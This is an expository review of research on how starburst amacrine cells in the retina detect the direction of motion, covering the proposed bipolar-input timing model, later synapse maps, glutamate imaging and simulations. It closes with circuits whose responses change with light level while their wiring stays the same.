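A bar moving outward reaches the near input at time zero, and that input's signal arrives at 100 milliseconds. The bar reaches the far input at 100 milliseconds, and that input's signal arrives immediately, so the two signals coincide. A bar moving inward reaches the far input first, and that signal arrives at time zero. The bar reaches the near input at 100 milliseconds, but the signal takes another 100 milliseconds to arrive, so the two signals are 200 milliseconds apart.

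For outward motion, the gap is the difference between the travel time and the delay, and for inward motion it is their sum. The arrangement therefore works best over a limited range of speeds.

| Speed of bar (mm per second) | Travel time (ms) | Gap, moving outward (ms) | Gap, moving inward (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 90 | 110 |

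At 5 millimetres per second the gaps are nearly equal, and at 0.1 the signals are far apart in both directions.

Even at the best speed, the dendrite must do more than add the signals. If each signal has a size of 1, the total over time is 2 whichever way the bar moves. Only the peak differs: it is 2 for outward motion and 1 for inward motion, so some later step must respond disproportionately to high peaks. For example, if the dendrite released transmitter only when its input exceeded 1.5, it would release some during outward motion and none during inward motion.

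### The model

The signals in the example are brief pulses, but a real type 2 response lasts long enough to blur the timing. Kim and colleagues' model uses the whole time course of each response. It treats the dendrite and the visual scene as lines and calculates the dendrite's output *O* at time *t*:

*O*(*t*) = [ ∫∫ *W*(*x*, *t* − *t*′) *I*(*x*, *t*′) d*x* d*t*′ ]⁺

Here *I*(*x*, *t*′) is the stimulus at position *x* and an earlier time *t*′. The filter *W* gives the effect that light at that position, that long ago, has on the dendrite now. The integral adds up these effects over all positions and times, and the raised plus sign sets any negative total to zero. This cutoff provides the disproportionate response that the example needed. A threshold of zero works because the input can fall below its resting level as well as rise above it.

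The wiring enters through the filter, which is the sum of two parts:

*W*(*x*, *t*) = *U*ₛ(*x*) *v*ₛ(*t*) + *U*ₜ(*x*) *v*ₜ(*t*)

The first part represents the sustained input from type 2 cells and the second the transient input from type 3a cells. Each *U* describes where along the dendrite the input lies, which Kim and colleagues estimated from their graphs of contact area. Each *v* describes how the response changes over time. With only one part, the model would respond equally to stripes drifting in either direction, however unevenly the inputs were spread along the dendrite. Its response depends on direction only because the two inputs differ in both position and timing.

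The model's best speed depends on the pattern as well as on the wiring. For drifting stripes, selectivity peaks at a speed equal to the width of one light-dark cycle divided by 2π times the delay. With the numbers from the example, stripes repeating every 200 micrometres would give the greatest selectivity at about 0.32 millimetres per second, and stripes repeating every 400 micrometres at about 0.64. In both cases about 1.6 cycles pass each point every second, so the model is tuned to the rate of flicker rather than to a fixed speed.

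### Relation to the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt developed their motion detector from experiments on how walking beetles steer in response to moving patterns. According to *From Photons to Behaviors*, a review of vision in flies, the detector delays the signal from one facet of the compound eye, then multiplies it by a less delayed signal from the neighbouring facet. The product is large only when the signals coincide.

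This scheme differs from Barlow and Levick's veto in the position of the delay. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* places the Hassenstein-Reichardt delay on the side where preferred motion enters the receptive field, and the Barlow-Levick delay on the side where null motion enters. Preferred motion enters a starburst dendrite's field near the cell body, where the slow type 2 cells make most of their contact. The proposed wiring therefore puts the delay on the same side as in a Hassenstein-Reichardt detector.

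Kim and colleagues' model only approximately matches the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, because it adds its inputs and then discards negative values, whereas the detector multiplies them. Their model also corresponds to only one subunit of the detector.

The model also includes part of the veto scheme. Its transient response first rises above the resting level and then dips below it. The rise comes earlier than the sustained response and adds to it during outward motion, as in the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector. The dip comes later than the sustained response and cancels it during inward motion, as in the Barlow-Levick detector. The model distinguishes the two directions with either phase alone, but it should do so better with both.

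The dip represents a bipolar cell releasing less glutamate than it does at rest. This isn't inhibition in the usual sense, since bipolar cells are thought only to excite. The cell can release less only if it releases a fair amount at rest, and Kim and colleagues suggested that this mechanism might work at least for faint stimuli.

### A delay before or after the synapse

A model from 2004 had already explained the outward preference with a delay in the dendrite itself. Starburst cells release their transmitter from the outer dendrite, so a signal that enters near the cell body has farther to travel than one that enters farther out. Outward motion would therefore bring the signals together at the output even if all the bipolar cells responded at the same speed.

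This explanation does not easily account for recordings from the cell body. Signals from the outer dendrite reach the cell body later than signals from nearby, the reverse of their order at the dendrite's tip. If conduction were the only source of delay, the voltage at the cell body should therefore be larger for inward motion, but recordings show that it is larger for outward motion. If the delay instead arises in the bipolar cells, before the signal reaches the dendrite, the outward preference should appear at every recording site. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrite might reconcile the older model with the recordings.

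Both delays could operate at once. Kim and colleagues calculated that conduction along a passive dendrite takes much less time than the lag between the two bipolar types, so the bipolar delay should dominate. They proposed testing this by recording at the cell body while stimulating different points along the dendrite. Responses to distant points should arrive later if conduction dominates and sooner if the bipolar delay does. *Two mechanisms for direction selectivity* (Wu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a modelling study of the primate starburst cell, still treats both delays as possible contributors.

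### Could branch depth explain the pattern?

The layout of the inner plexiform layer might explain the contact pattern without any selectivity between cells. Type 2 axons branch nearer the inner nuclear layer than type 3a axons. An Off starburst dendrite starts from a cell body in the inner nuclear layer and descends past the type 2 axons before levelling out. Kim and colleagues found that it still descends slightly between 20 and 80 micrometres from the cell body, a tilt too small to see in a single dendrite but clear in the average. Farther from the cell body, the dendrite therefore overlaps less with type 2 axons and more with type 3a axons.

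To see how much this mattered, the team calculated how much contact each bipolar type would make with starburst cells if their branches were arranged independently of each other. At each depth, they multiplied the densities of the two sets of branches, then summed the products over all depths. They repeated this at different distances from the starburst cell body and compared the results with the contact they had measured.

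Depth alone predicted some decline in type 2 contact with distance, but the observed decline was much steeper. It also predicted substantial contact from types 3b and 4, which branch at the same depth as type 3a, yet type 3a made far more contact than either. It did not predict the sharp drop in type 3a contact near the tips, where the dendrites stay at a constant depth. The Off pattern therefore seems to depend on cell type as well as depth.

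The failure of overlap in depth to predict type 4's contacts matters especially for the hypothesis, because it would have led to the wrong preferred direction. Type 4 cells respond later than type 2 cells, so they would favour inward motion if they supplied much of the distant input, as their depth would suggest.

### The On pathway

On starburst cells lie on the other side of the inner plexiform layer and look like mirror images of the Off cells. Greene and colleagues examined whether the On cells' inputs are arranged the same way, using 77 On starburst cells and 271 On bipolar axons from e2198. This time volunteers reconstructed all but two of the starburst cells.

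Type 7 bipolar cells mostly touched On starburst dendrites near the cell body, while types 5i and 5t mostly touched them at an intermediate distance. If type 7 is sustained and types 5i and 5t are transient, this is the same plan as in the Off pathway. However, the On inputs lay closer to the cell body than their Off counterparts, two transient types contributed instead of one, and bipolar contact near the dendrite tips was even scarcer.

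The On result is weaker evidence that starburst cells connect selectively. Depth alone predicts the contact of these three types well, except for the drop near the tips, so the steep descent of the inner dendrites may explain most of the pattern. This matters for how the circuit forms but not necessarily for what it does, because an input that is near the cell body only because of how the layers are arranged could still provide a useful delay.

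The bigger problem is timing, for which Greene and colleagues relied mainly on a general rule. Bipolar cells that branch near the middle of the inner plexiform layer tend to be transient, and those that branch near its edges tend to be sustained. By this rule type 7 is sustained and type 5 is transient, but Greene and colleagues noted that one set of recordings disagreed. More recently, *Cone bipolar cell synapses generate transient versus sustained signals* (2025) reported that types 5i, 6 and 7 responded to light indistinguishably. The glutamate reaching different ganglion cells did differ, settling during a light stimulus at 21 per cent of its peak around the dendrites of one transient type and at 44 per cent around those of a sustained type. A bipolar cell's type may therefore be a poor guide to the timing of its signal without measurements of release at the synapses in question.

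### What the map did not supply

The map supplied the positions of the contacts and very little else in the model. Kim and colleagues had no reliable way to recognise bipolar synapses in e2198, so they used contact area as a substitute for input strength. They took the timing from other retinas. They also already knew that starburst dendrites respond best to outward motion, and looked for wiring that would explain it. Finding the predicted contacts did test their hypothesis about the wiring, but the model did not predict a previously unknown response.

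The delay was measured in other experiments, so the explanation depends on matching the cells in e2198 to the cells recorded there. Types 1 and 2 could be confused because both branch close to the inner nuclear layer. Kim and colleagues separated them into two groups by the thickness of their branching, then used the number of cells in each group to decide which type it was. Their assignment was the reverse of the one Helmstaedter and colleagues had made a year earlier. A mistake could attach the wrong delay to the cells, though it would not change where they touch the dendrite.

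The same contacts would favour inward motion if the near cells were faster, and neither direction if the two types released glutamate onto starburst dendrites at the same time. Only recordings could exclude these possibilities. Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022) were among those who later measured the input directly, in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity*.

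### The paper and its press release

In their abstract, Kim and colleagues write that they "found evidence" for the two contact preferences and use a model to show how such wiring "could" make the dendrites selective. Eyewire's press release, *Gamers map neural circuit that “sees” motion*, is also careful in places, describing the result as a new answer suggested by the wiring diagram. But its headline presents the circuit as established and credits the players with mapping it, although they did not trace the bipolar cells. The release also gives the delay as about 50 milliseconds, the lower end of the paper's range.

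The release goes well beyond the data when it says that the study "finally traces two pathways all the way through the retina", starting at the photoreceptors. The block contained only part of the inner nuclear layer, and most of the bipolar cell bodies lay outside it, as did their connections with photoreceptors. The team followed bipolar axons to starburst cells. Earlier work supplied the rest of each pathway, including the connection from starburst to ganglion cells, which Briggman and colleagues had mapped.

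Eyewire also used the result in its release to defend the value of connectomes, which Seung had debated with the neuroscientist Tony Movshon in 2012. Sceptics had objected that a static wiring diagram doesn't help to explain activity that changes over time. Eyewire replied that fixed wiring can matter a great deal even when the thing perceived is moving. The map did produce a specific hypothesis that recordings alone had not suggested, along with an experiment that could count against it. But the part of the explanation that concerns time, the lag between the two bipolar types, came entirely from recordings, so the study also gives the sceptics' objection some support.

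## 2016 to 2023: Tests of the proposed starburst wiring

In their 2014 model, Kim, Greene and colleagues used contact area in place of synapses and took bipolar cell timing from other retinas. Either substitution could have misled them. Over the next nine years, one group mapped the actual synapses on starburst dendrites, and several others tried to measure the timing of the excitation reaching those dendrites.

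### A map of visible synapses

In *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina* (2016), Ding, Smith, Briggman and colleagues mapped synapses in a block of mouse retina, using a conventional stain that makes synapses visible. They started from synapses on one On-Off direction-selective ganglion cell, traced back to two On and two Off starburst cells near the middle of the block, and then marked the synapses on all four starburst cells.

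Synapses from amacrine cells lay on the inner third of the starburst dendrite, those from bipolar cells mostly on the inner two-thirds, and the starburst cell's own output synapses on the outer third. Kim, Greene and colleagues had also found little bipolar contact near the tips. In *A Role for Synaptic Input Distribution in a Dendritic Computation* (2016), Vlasits and colleagues reported that light falling on a starburst cell's outermost dendrites does not excite the cell.

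In the rabbit, anatomists had found both excitatory and inhibitory inputs along the whole dendrite, mixed with the outputs near the tips. Ding and colleagues concluded that mouse and rabbit starburst cells are wired differently. They compared their four mouse cells with a 1991 diagram of about half the dendrites of one rabbit cell. This is a small sample, but other rabbit studies had also found starburst cells connecting to one another near their tips.

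The bipolar synapses on Off starburst cells only partly matched the 2014 hypothesis. Most came from types 1, 2 and 3a. Type 1 synapses lay near the cell body and type 3a synapses farther out, but type 2 synapses overlapped with both. Kim, Greene and colleagues had instead found that type 2 dominated near the cell body and type 1 made little contact. Swapping the names of types 1 and 2, which are easy to confuse, would not resolve the disagreement, because the 2014 map had two main sources of input and the 2016 map had three. Ding and colleagues pointed out that an input spread across both regions would weaken the proposed mechanism, whatever its timing.

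ON starburst cells matched the earlier contact map more closely, with type 7 synapses near the cell body and type 5 synapses farther out. A synapse's distance from the cell body correlated with its depth in the inner plexiform layer, so Ding and colleagues suggested that starburst dendrites may simply connect to whichever bipolar cells they meet at each depth. They also cited recordings in which type 7 cells responded transiently, whereas the hypothesis requires sustained input near the cell body.

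### Inhibition between starburst cells

The same map better supported a rival explanation, in which starburst cells sharpen one another's direction preference through inhibition. Most of the amacrine synapses came from neighbouring starburst cells, and the connected dendrites tended to point in opposite directions, as this explanation requires.

To test whether starburst cells select opposing partners, Ding and colleagues examined every place where the outer part of a neighbour's dendrite passed within a micrometre of one of the mapped cells. The angles between the dendrites at these places did not differ significantly from the angles at actual synapses, so the pattern seems to follow from the cells' spacing. Branch overlap predicts the wiring between starburst cells well, but it fails badly for the connections from starburst to ganglion cells.

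Ding and colleagues then built a computer model of one starburst cell surrounded by six others. When a bar moved outward along a dendrite of the central cell, excitation reached the tip before the neighbours' inhibition took effect. When the bar moved inward, inhibition came first and reduced the response. When they spread the bipolar inputs along the whole dendrite, the tip preferred inward motion. In the model, the dendrite's preference for outward motion therefore depends on keeping excitation away from the tips, even if every bipolar cell has the same timing.

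Moving the model starburst cells farther apart, to imitate the rabbit, made neighbours connect near their tips. The mouse and rabbit versions of the model were both direction-selective at speeds above 0.5 millimetres per second. At lower speeds the rabbit version lost selectivity because inhibition and excitation no longer overlapped enough in time, while the mouse version stayed selective down to 0.1 millimetres per second.

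This difference may compensate for the size of the eye. One degree of the visual field covers about 30 micrometres of a mouse's retina and 150 micrometres of a rabbit's. The image of an object moving at 10 degrees per second therefore crosses the mouse's retina at 0.3 millimetres per second and the rabbit's at 1.5 millimetres per second. The mouse wiring could allow a small eye to detect motion at the same angular speeds as a larger one.

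### Testing the model with calcium

To test the prediction about speed, Ding and colleagues filled mouse On starburst cells with a calcium-sensitive dye and swept bars of light across the retina. The 41 varicosities they measured, from three cells, remained selective at 0.1 millimetres per second, as the model predicted. This result does not show that inhibition between starburst cells is responsible, because the arrangement that Kim, Greene and colleagues proposed could also help at low speeds. Ding and colleagues did not test rabbit starburst cells and relied instead on published recordings from rabbit ganglion cells.

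Blocking inhibition was a more direct test. The researchers showed expanding and contracting rings that covered only the dendrites of the recorded cell, then repeated the stimulus with a drug that blocks GABA receptors. The average selectivity index of 74 varicosities fell from 0.46 to 0.17, where 0 means equal responses to outward and inward motion. With moving bars, the drug had its largest effect at high contrast. In the model without inhibition, a high-contrast bar drives the dendrite close to its maximum response in both directions, so the two responses can differ only slightly.

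These experiments suggest that, under some conditions, inhibition supplies much of the dendrite's selectivity but not all of it. The drug may also have changed the timing of bipolar cells, whose axon terminals also carry GABA receptors. Ding and colleagues replied that, if this mattered, the drug should also reduce selectivity in rabbit starburst dendrites, but earlier studies had found that it does not. However, their own map suggests that the mouse and rabbit are wired differently, so the rabbit results may not apply to the mouse.

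Hanson and colleagues later showed that ganglion cells can remain selective even when starburst dendrites do not, so the drug's effect on the dendrites does not indicate how much the ganglion cells depend on this inhibition.

### Recordings from the cell body

Two groups tested the timing of the bipolar inputs by recording excitatory currents in starburst cells, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Time course of EPSCs in ON‐type starburst amacrine cells* (2016), Stincic and colleagues stimulated On cells with light either near the cell body or farther out. The currents had the same time course in both cases, so the group concluded that an ordered arrangement of sustained and transient inputs cannot cause directional GABA release from On starburst cells.

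In 2017 Fransen and Borghuis reported that the timing of excitation varies across the dendrites of both On and Off starburst cells. In their simulations this pattern was enough to produce strong direction selectivity, and they concluded that it is one way the mammalian retina detects motion.

The results of Fransen and Borghuis conflict directly with those of Stincic and colleagues only for the On pathway. Stincic and colleagues recorded only from On cells. Fransen and Borghuis found the clearest differences in Off cells, according to a later summary in *Heterogeneous presynaptic receptive fields contribute to directional tuning in starburst amacrine cells* (Gaynes, Budoff and colleagues, 2023).

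Both groups also had difficulty measuring distant synapses from the cell body. In this kind of recording, an amplifier holds the cell body at a fixed voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. Current from a nearby synapse reaches the electrode almost unchanged, but current from a distant one must first travel along a dendrite only about 0.2 micrometres wide. Some of it leaks through the membrane, and some briefly charges the membrane before moving on, so a sharp pulse arrives smaller and more spread out.

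The amplifier also has little control over the voltage far from the cell body. When a distant synapse opens, the local voltage changes, which alters the current through that synapse. In a simulation by Ding and colleagues, control was poor even in the inner dendrites.

This blurring could hide the difference the hypothesis predicts. It lowers a brief peak more than a long plateau, so transient signals from the outer dendrite would look more sustained, and so more like signals from near the cell body. Stincic and colleagues anticipated this problem and simulated reconstructed starburst dendrites, finding that blurring did not significantly change the time course of distant inputs. But that conclusion depends on how accurately the simulation represents the dendrite. Measuring the signals at the synapses would avoid the problem.

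### Measuring glutamate along a dendrite

Srivastava and colleagues made such a measurement in 2022 with iGluSnFR, a protein on the cell surface that brightens when glutamate binds to it. They used a virus to make starburst cells in living mice produce the sensor. In a few retinas, only scattered On starburst cells produced it, so the team could follow single dendrites outward from the cell body and see how much glutamate arrived at each point.

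They lit the retina with a stationary spot, 200 micrometres across, for two seconds. At each point they divided the average signal during the last second by the peak signal, so a perfectly steady response would give 1 and one that had died away completely would give 0. The ratio averaged 0.33 near the cell body and 0.16 farther out, in 20 dendrites from four mice. The peaks were about the same height everywhere, but the later part of the response was much smaller on the outer dendrite. The difference also appeared in retinas where most starburst cells had the sensor, with averages of 0.34 and 0.21 across 805 locations.

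The sensor slows the signal, because the glow from a single vesicle takes about 30 milliseconds to fade. To correct for this, Srivastava and colleagues calculated the rate of vesicle release that would produce the brightness they had recorded. Towards the end of the spot, sites near the cell body were releasing about three vesicles per second and distant sites about one. The calculation assumes that the glows from separate vesicles add up and that glutamate does not accumulate between them.

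They also placed the sensor on the axon terminals of type 7 bipolar cells and found sustained release there, which supports the idea that type 7 supplies the sustained input near the cell body. They could not get type 5 cells to produce the sensor, so the source of the transient input farther out is inferred from the synapse map.

Earlier imaging studies had found that most On bipolar types release glutamate with similar timing. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this similarity to the small spots used in those studies. In their experiments, the difference between inner and outer dendrites was clearest with spots more than 200 micrometres wide. This difference persisted when drugs blocked inhibition, so they suspect it depends partly on excitatory networks, such as bipolar cells joined by gap junctions. The release sites themselves may also contribute, as the 2025 study of cone bipolar synapses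 suggests.

The difference disappeared when Srivastava and colleagues used white noise, which flickers rapidly and at random. The glutamate signal then rose and dipped below its resting level on both parts of the dendrite. The 2014 model works only if the outer input dips and the inner one does not. The researchers concluded that bipolar timing is unlikely to help starburst cells detect direction when the scene keeps changing quickly.

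### Duration instead of delay

Kim, Greene and colleagues had expected the inner input to start later than the outer one. Srivastava and colleagues found that the two started at about the same time and rose equally fast, but that the inner input lasted longer. Because they studied only On cells, their result does not rule out a delay in the Off pathway, for which the 2014 model was built.

A difference in duration can still favour outward motion. Suppose each input begins with a burst of size 1, after which the inner input settles at 0.33 and the outer one at 0.16, as in the recordings. A wide bar moving slowly outward reaches the inner input first. That input has settled at 0.33 by the time the outer burst arrives, so the total peaks at 1.33. If the bar moves inward, the outer input has settled at 0.16 when the inner burst arrives, and the total peaks at 1.16. The outward peak is only about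 15 per cent higher, although calcium channels in the dendrite could amplify the difference.

This works only if the bar is slow enough for the first burst to fade before the second begins. If the inputs are 50 micrometres apart, a bar moving at 0.15 millimetres per second takes a third of a second to travel between them. At 2 millimetres per second it takes 25 milliseconds, so the bursts largely overlap and the total approaches 2 in both directions. The bar must also be wide enough to keep stimulating the first input when it reaches the second, since otherwise there is no plateau to add.

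Srivastava and colleagues simulated a single dendrite to see how much the measured timing could contribute to direction selectivity. The dendrite had six inner and 12 outer inputs, placed according to Ding and colleagues' map. A bar 400 micrometres wide produced the strongest direction selectivity at speeds below 0.5 millimetres per second. Swapping the timing of the inner and outer inputs reversed the preferred direction, and giving all the inputs the same timing weakened the preference.

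Srivastava and colleagues say their measurements directly support space-time wiring, but only "under specific stimulus conditions". Real starburst dendrites are also direction-selective at speeds up to 2 millimetres per second, where bipolar timing made little difference in the model, so something else must account for their selectivity there.

### Moving stimuli and evolved models

A response to a stationary spot may not show how a bipolar cell responds to motion. The spot covers the centre and surround of the cell's receptive field at once, whereas a moving bar enters the surround first. Gaynes and colleagues therefore measured glutamate on On and Off starburst cells while bars moved across the retina at five speeds. They sorted the responses into seven groups for On cells and six for Off cells.

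The groups that responded latest to a flash tended to respond earliest to a moving bar. Gaynes and colleagues explain this by receptive field size. A bipolar cell with a wide receptive field begins to respond when the bar reaches the edge of the field, sometimes before it reaches the cell, and this earlier start can outweigh a slower reaction to light. A delay measured with stationary stimuli, as in the 2014 model, therefore does not reliably predict the order in which signals arrive during motion.

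Before using these recordings in a model, Gaynes and colleagues looked for the ideal bipolar inputs. They simulated a complete starburst cell with 200 inputs, divided into an inner and an outer group, and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the timing and receptive fields that gave the best direction selectivity. The algorithm began with random settings and tested 16 versions of the model at a time. In each of 100 generations, it kept the two best and replaced the rest with slightly altered copies of them. To score well, a model had to produce a calcium signal of reasonable size and a strong preference for outward motion.

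The algorithm arrived at an arrangement like the one Kim, Greene and colleagues had proposed, with brief signals on the outer dendrite and slower, delayed signals near the cell body. A difference in duration alone worked almost as well as the full set of differences. A difference in the width of the receptive fields helped less.

Gaynes and colleagues then replaced the invented inputs with ones fitted to their recordings. They tried every pairing of response groups on the inner and outer dendrite, while the algorithm adjusted the starburst cell's electrical properties. They measured selectivity as the difference between the peak responses to outward and inward motion, divided by the sum of the two. The table also gives this index as the ratio of the two responses.

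| Bipolar inputs in the model | Selectivity index | Outward response divided by inward |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, inner and outer free to differ | 37% | 2.2 |
| Recorded from Off cells, best pairing | 21% | 1.5 |
| Recorded from On cells, best pairing | 17% | 1.4 |
| Recorded from Off cells, same everywhere | 7% | 1.2 |
| Recorded from On cells, same everywhere | 5% | 1.1 |

Arranging the recorded inputs by timing roughly tripled the selectivity, but it remained well below what the invented inputs produced, mainly because real glutamate release is too slow. In the best On pairing, the outer signal took about 300 milliseconds to rise, compared with 45 in the ideal model, and the inner signal lasted about four times too long. Allowing the algorithm to mix more than two response groups along the dendrite did not help.

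Gaynes and colleagues concluded that bipolar timing could contribute to the starburst cell's selectivity but is too weak to explain what experimenters observe. They regard their figures as an upper limit because the algorithm could put each response group where it worked best, whereas the bipolar types overlap on a real dendrite. A reviewer, in comments published with the paper, wrote that it had "firmly established" a limited role for space-time wiring.

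That judgement may be a little too strong. The upper limit applies to a simulated dendrite that had calcium channels but not the sodium channels that Ding and colleagues included in their model, and a real dendrite might amplify the same inputs more. It is also unclear which cells produced the recorded signals, because there were more response groups than bipolar types known to contact starburst cells. Gaynes and colleagues suggest that gap junctions may give cells of one type different receptive fields, or that the sensor picked up glutamate from nearby amacrine cells.

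The simulations also suggested that the dendritic branches of a starburst cell may not work independently. A signal from one branch weakens more than twentyfold before it reaches a branch on the other side of the cell body, but a large moving object activates many branches at once. In the model, inputs on all the other branches together depolarised a branch by about 13 millivolts, slightly more than the 11 millivolts from its own inputs.

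### Starburst cells in the primate retina

Physiologists had looked for direction-selective ganglion cells in the primate retina for decades without success. In *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (2022), Kim, Peterson and colleagues identified an On-Off type in the macaque. It makes up about 1.5 per cent of ganglion cells in the peripheral retina, which may be why earlier surveys missed it. The team also made the first recordings from primate starburst cells. As in mice and rabbits, calcium signals near the tips of the dendrites were larger for outward motion.

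Kim, Peterson and colleagues reconstructed part of an On starburst cell and found inputs from two kinds of bipolar cell. Midget bipolar cells, which give sustained responses, contacted the whole dendrite. DB4/5 bipolar cells, which respond transiently, contacted only the outer part. This resembles the arrangement proposed for the mouse, except that bipolar input extends to the tips. In Ding and colleagues' mouse model, spreading excitation along the whole dendrite reversed the direction preference. Since this cell does receive excitation at its tips, keeping excitation away from them cannot be a requirement in every species.

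The bipolar cells that excite the macaque starburst cell were also an unexpected source of its surround. They have surrounds of their own, so light in the starburst cell's surround opposed its response even without GABA. Kim, Peterson and colleagues found that this surround was critical for the cell's preference for expanding rings over contracting ones.

This finding complicates the interpretation of earlier experiments with rings, which Hausselt and colleagues used to argue for a mechanism inside the dendrite and Ding and colleagues used to test the effect of blocking inhibition. Wu and colleagues explain that when a stimulus first appears inside a bipolar cell's receptive field and then moves, the bipolar cell can respond differently to the two directions. Part of the preference measured with rings may therefore arise before the signal reaches the starburst cell.

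In their own model of the macaque cell, Wu and colleagues used bars that crossed the entire receptive field. They compared a version with both kinds of bipolar cell to one with only sustained inputs. Any preference in the all-sustained version had to come from how signals travel and add up along the dendrite. This mechanism dominated for small, fast objects, while differences in bipolar timing contributed most for large, slow ones.

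Srivastava and colleagues found the same dependence on speed in their mouse model, which was based on measured glutamate signals. Wu and colleagues had no such measurements for the macaque and assumed plausible responses for the bipolar cells. If macaque bipolar cells respond faster than mouse bipolar cells, as Gaynes and colleagues speculate, the timing of their responses could matter more.

### Separating the mechanisms

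At least three mechanisms could make a starburst dendrite prefer outward motion: the timing of its bipolar inputs, inhibition from its neighbours, and the electrical properties of the dendrite itself. The groups that favour each mechanism have good evidence that it can contribute. It is harder to tell how much each contributes during ordinary vision, because removing one may alter the others, and because their importance changes with the speed, size and contrast of the stimulus.

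Neither Srivastava and colleagues nor Gaynes and colleagues showed which glutamate signals reach each part of a starburst dendrite during motion, but this gap would be fairly easy to fill. Srivastava and colleagues knew where on the dendrite each signal arrived but used stationary spots. Gaynes and colleagues used moving bars but did not know where on a dendrite their response groups belonged. A reviewer of the later paper suggested giving the sensor to only a few starburst cells, as Srivastava and colleagues had done. Researchers could show moving bars to such a retina and measure calcium at the tip of the same dendrite to see how well the signals predict its output.

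An experimenter would need to control the inputs directly to separate cause from correlation. They could bathe the retina in a compound that releases glutamate where a laser strikes it, block the normal signals from bipolar cells and other starburst cells, and stimulate points along a single dendrite in sequence. If identical pulses still produced a larger calcium signal when the sequence ran outward from the cell body than when it ran inward, the preference would have to come from the dendrite. The experimenter could then make the pulses near the cell body last longer, as the natural inputs there do in Srivastava and colleagues' recordings. If their model is right, this should strengthen the preference when the sequence imitates an object moving at 0.15 millimetres per second, and make little difference at 2 millimetres per second.

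## Responses that change while the wiring stays the same

Starburst dendrites rely on different mechanisms for different stimuli, and other retinal responses change even more. When the light gets brighter, or a strong pattern keeps moving across the retina, some cells begin to signal something different within minutes or seconds. That is probably too fast for them to have formed new connections, so the same wiring map must be compatible with several behaviours, and something missing from the map determines which one occurs.

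### A small circuit with more than one rhythm

Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, use invertebrate circuits that anatomists had already mapped to ask what neuroscientists need to know besides the connections. They emphasise the electrical dynamics of neurons, parallel circuits, and neuromodulation, in which a chemical alters how neurons or synapses behave. The retina has all three. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, by researchers who mapped the wiring of a nematode worm, similarly calls wiring diagrams probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but perhaps not sufficient.

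The best-known example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. One AB neuron and two PD neurons set the pace of its faster rhythm. Gap junctions join the three cells, so they normally fire together. They inhibit the same target neurons, which fire when the inhibition wears off. From the connections alone, AB and PD seem to have the same function.

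Eve Marder and Judith Eisen found that the AB and PD neurons use different transmitters. AB inhibits its targets briefly with glutamate, while PD inhibits the same targets for longer with acetylcholine. Dopamine excites AB but quietens PD. Suppose AB's inhibition lasts 100 milliseconds and PD's lasts 300. The targets normally can't fire for 300 milliseconds, but when dopamine silences PD they can fire after 100. This shifts the timing of the muscle contractions, although every synapse is still in place. A wiring diagram doesn't show the state of the ion channels in AB and PD, which dopamine alters. *Women in Neuroscience*, which profiles Marder, says her work with Eisen changed the course of the field by revealing how flexible neuronal circuits are.

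### Release rates and coupling in the rod pathway

The retina works over an enormous range of brightness, and the route from rods through AII cells behaves differently as the light level changes. In starlight, a photon absorbed by one of the thousands of rods that feed a ganglion cell can make the cell fire. According to *Flexible Neural Hardware Supports Dynamic Computations in Retina* (Rivlin-Etzion, Grimes and Rieke, 2018), the same amplification at one photon per rod per second would make the ganglion cell fire about 1,000 times per second. The synapse from rod bipolar cells to AII cells helps prevent this. Between about 1 and 250 photons per rod per second, its gain falls in proportion to the background light, partly because the rod bipolar cells run short of vesicles. The AII cell then responds to contrast instead of the absolute change in light.

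Grimes and colleagues found a further change in the mouse's On alpha cells, a type of large ganglion cell. They brightened one half of the cell's receptive field while darkening the other by the same amount, then swapped the two. The effects cancelled at about 0.5 photons per rod per second, and the cell hardly responded. At about 100, the cell responded to every swap, so it had become sensitive to the pattern of light as well as the total amount.

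The change seems to start with a fall in the rod bipolar cells' steady release of transmitter. This lowers the resting voltage of the AII cells and the On cone bipolar cells coupled to them. At the lower voltage, the cone bipolar cells pass on increases in light much better than decreases. For example, if the bright half of a stimulus contributes +1 and the dark half −1, the total is 0. If the bipolar synapses transmit only a fifth of the decrease, the total is 0.8. The number of synapses is the same in both cases, but their release rate differs, and the reconstruction does not show it.

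Gap junctions can also change in strength. *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code* describes a light-dependent dopamine signal that spreads throughout the retina and regulates the gap junctions of AII and horizontal cells. The current through a gap junction depends on how many channels it has, how many are open, how easily each one conducts, and the voltage difference between the two cells. An electron micrograph shows at best the size of the junction. If the share of open channels fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, coupling would be ten times weaker, but a count of junctions like the one from RC1 would stay the same.

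In bright light, signals can also travel backwards through the same junctions, from the On cone bipolar cells to the AII cells, and so influence the Off pathway. A map can show the junction but not the direction of the current, which depends on which cell is at the higher voltage.

Even the mechanism of inhibition can change. *The mode of retinal presynaptic inhibition switches with light intensity* reports that in dim light, GABA and glycine rapidly inhibit the axon terminals of rod bipolar cells over a wide area. In bright light, most of the inhibition is slower and more local, and comes from a chloride current through glutamate transporters on the terminals. Counting only the amacrine synapses on a rod bipolar cell would miss this second kind of inhibition.

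### A surround that switches on

In 2013 Karl Farrow, Botond Roska and colleagues described a more abrupt change. They recorded from PV1, a large On ganglion cell in the mouse, while showing it spots of light 400 and 1,000 micrometres wide at many levels of brightness. In dim light the cell had no inhibitory surround. At about 10 photons per rod per second, the response to the larger spot suddenly dropped, while the response to the smaller one did not change. According to CORDIS's *Final Publishable Summary Report* on the project, the surround reached full strength in less than 15 seconds. The change was reversible.

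Drugs that blocked either GABA receptors or impulses greatly reduced the inhibition, but drugs that blocked glycine receptors did not. The inhibition therefore probably came from an amacrine cell that uses GABA and fires impulses. The inhibition also had to spread widely. The team proposed a cell whose branches span more than a millimetre, compared with about 300 micrometres for the ganglion cell. This cell was far too large to fit in the patch that Helmstaedter and colleagues mapped in the same year.

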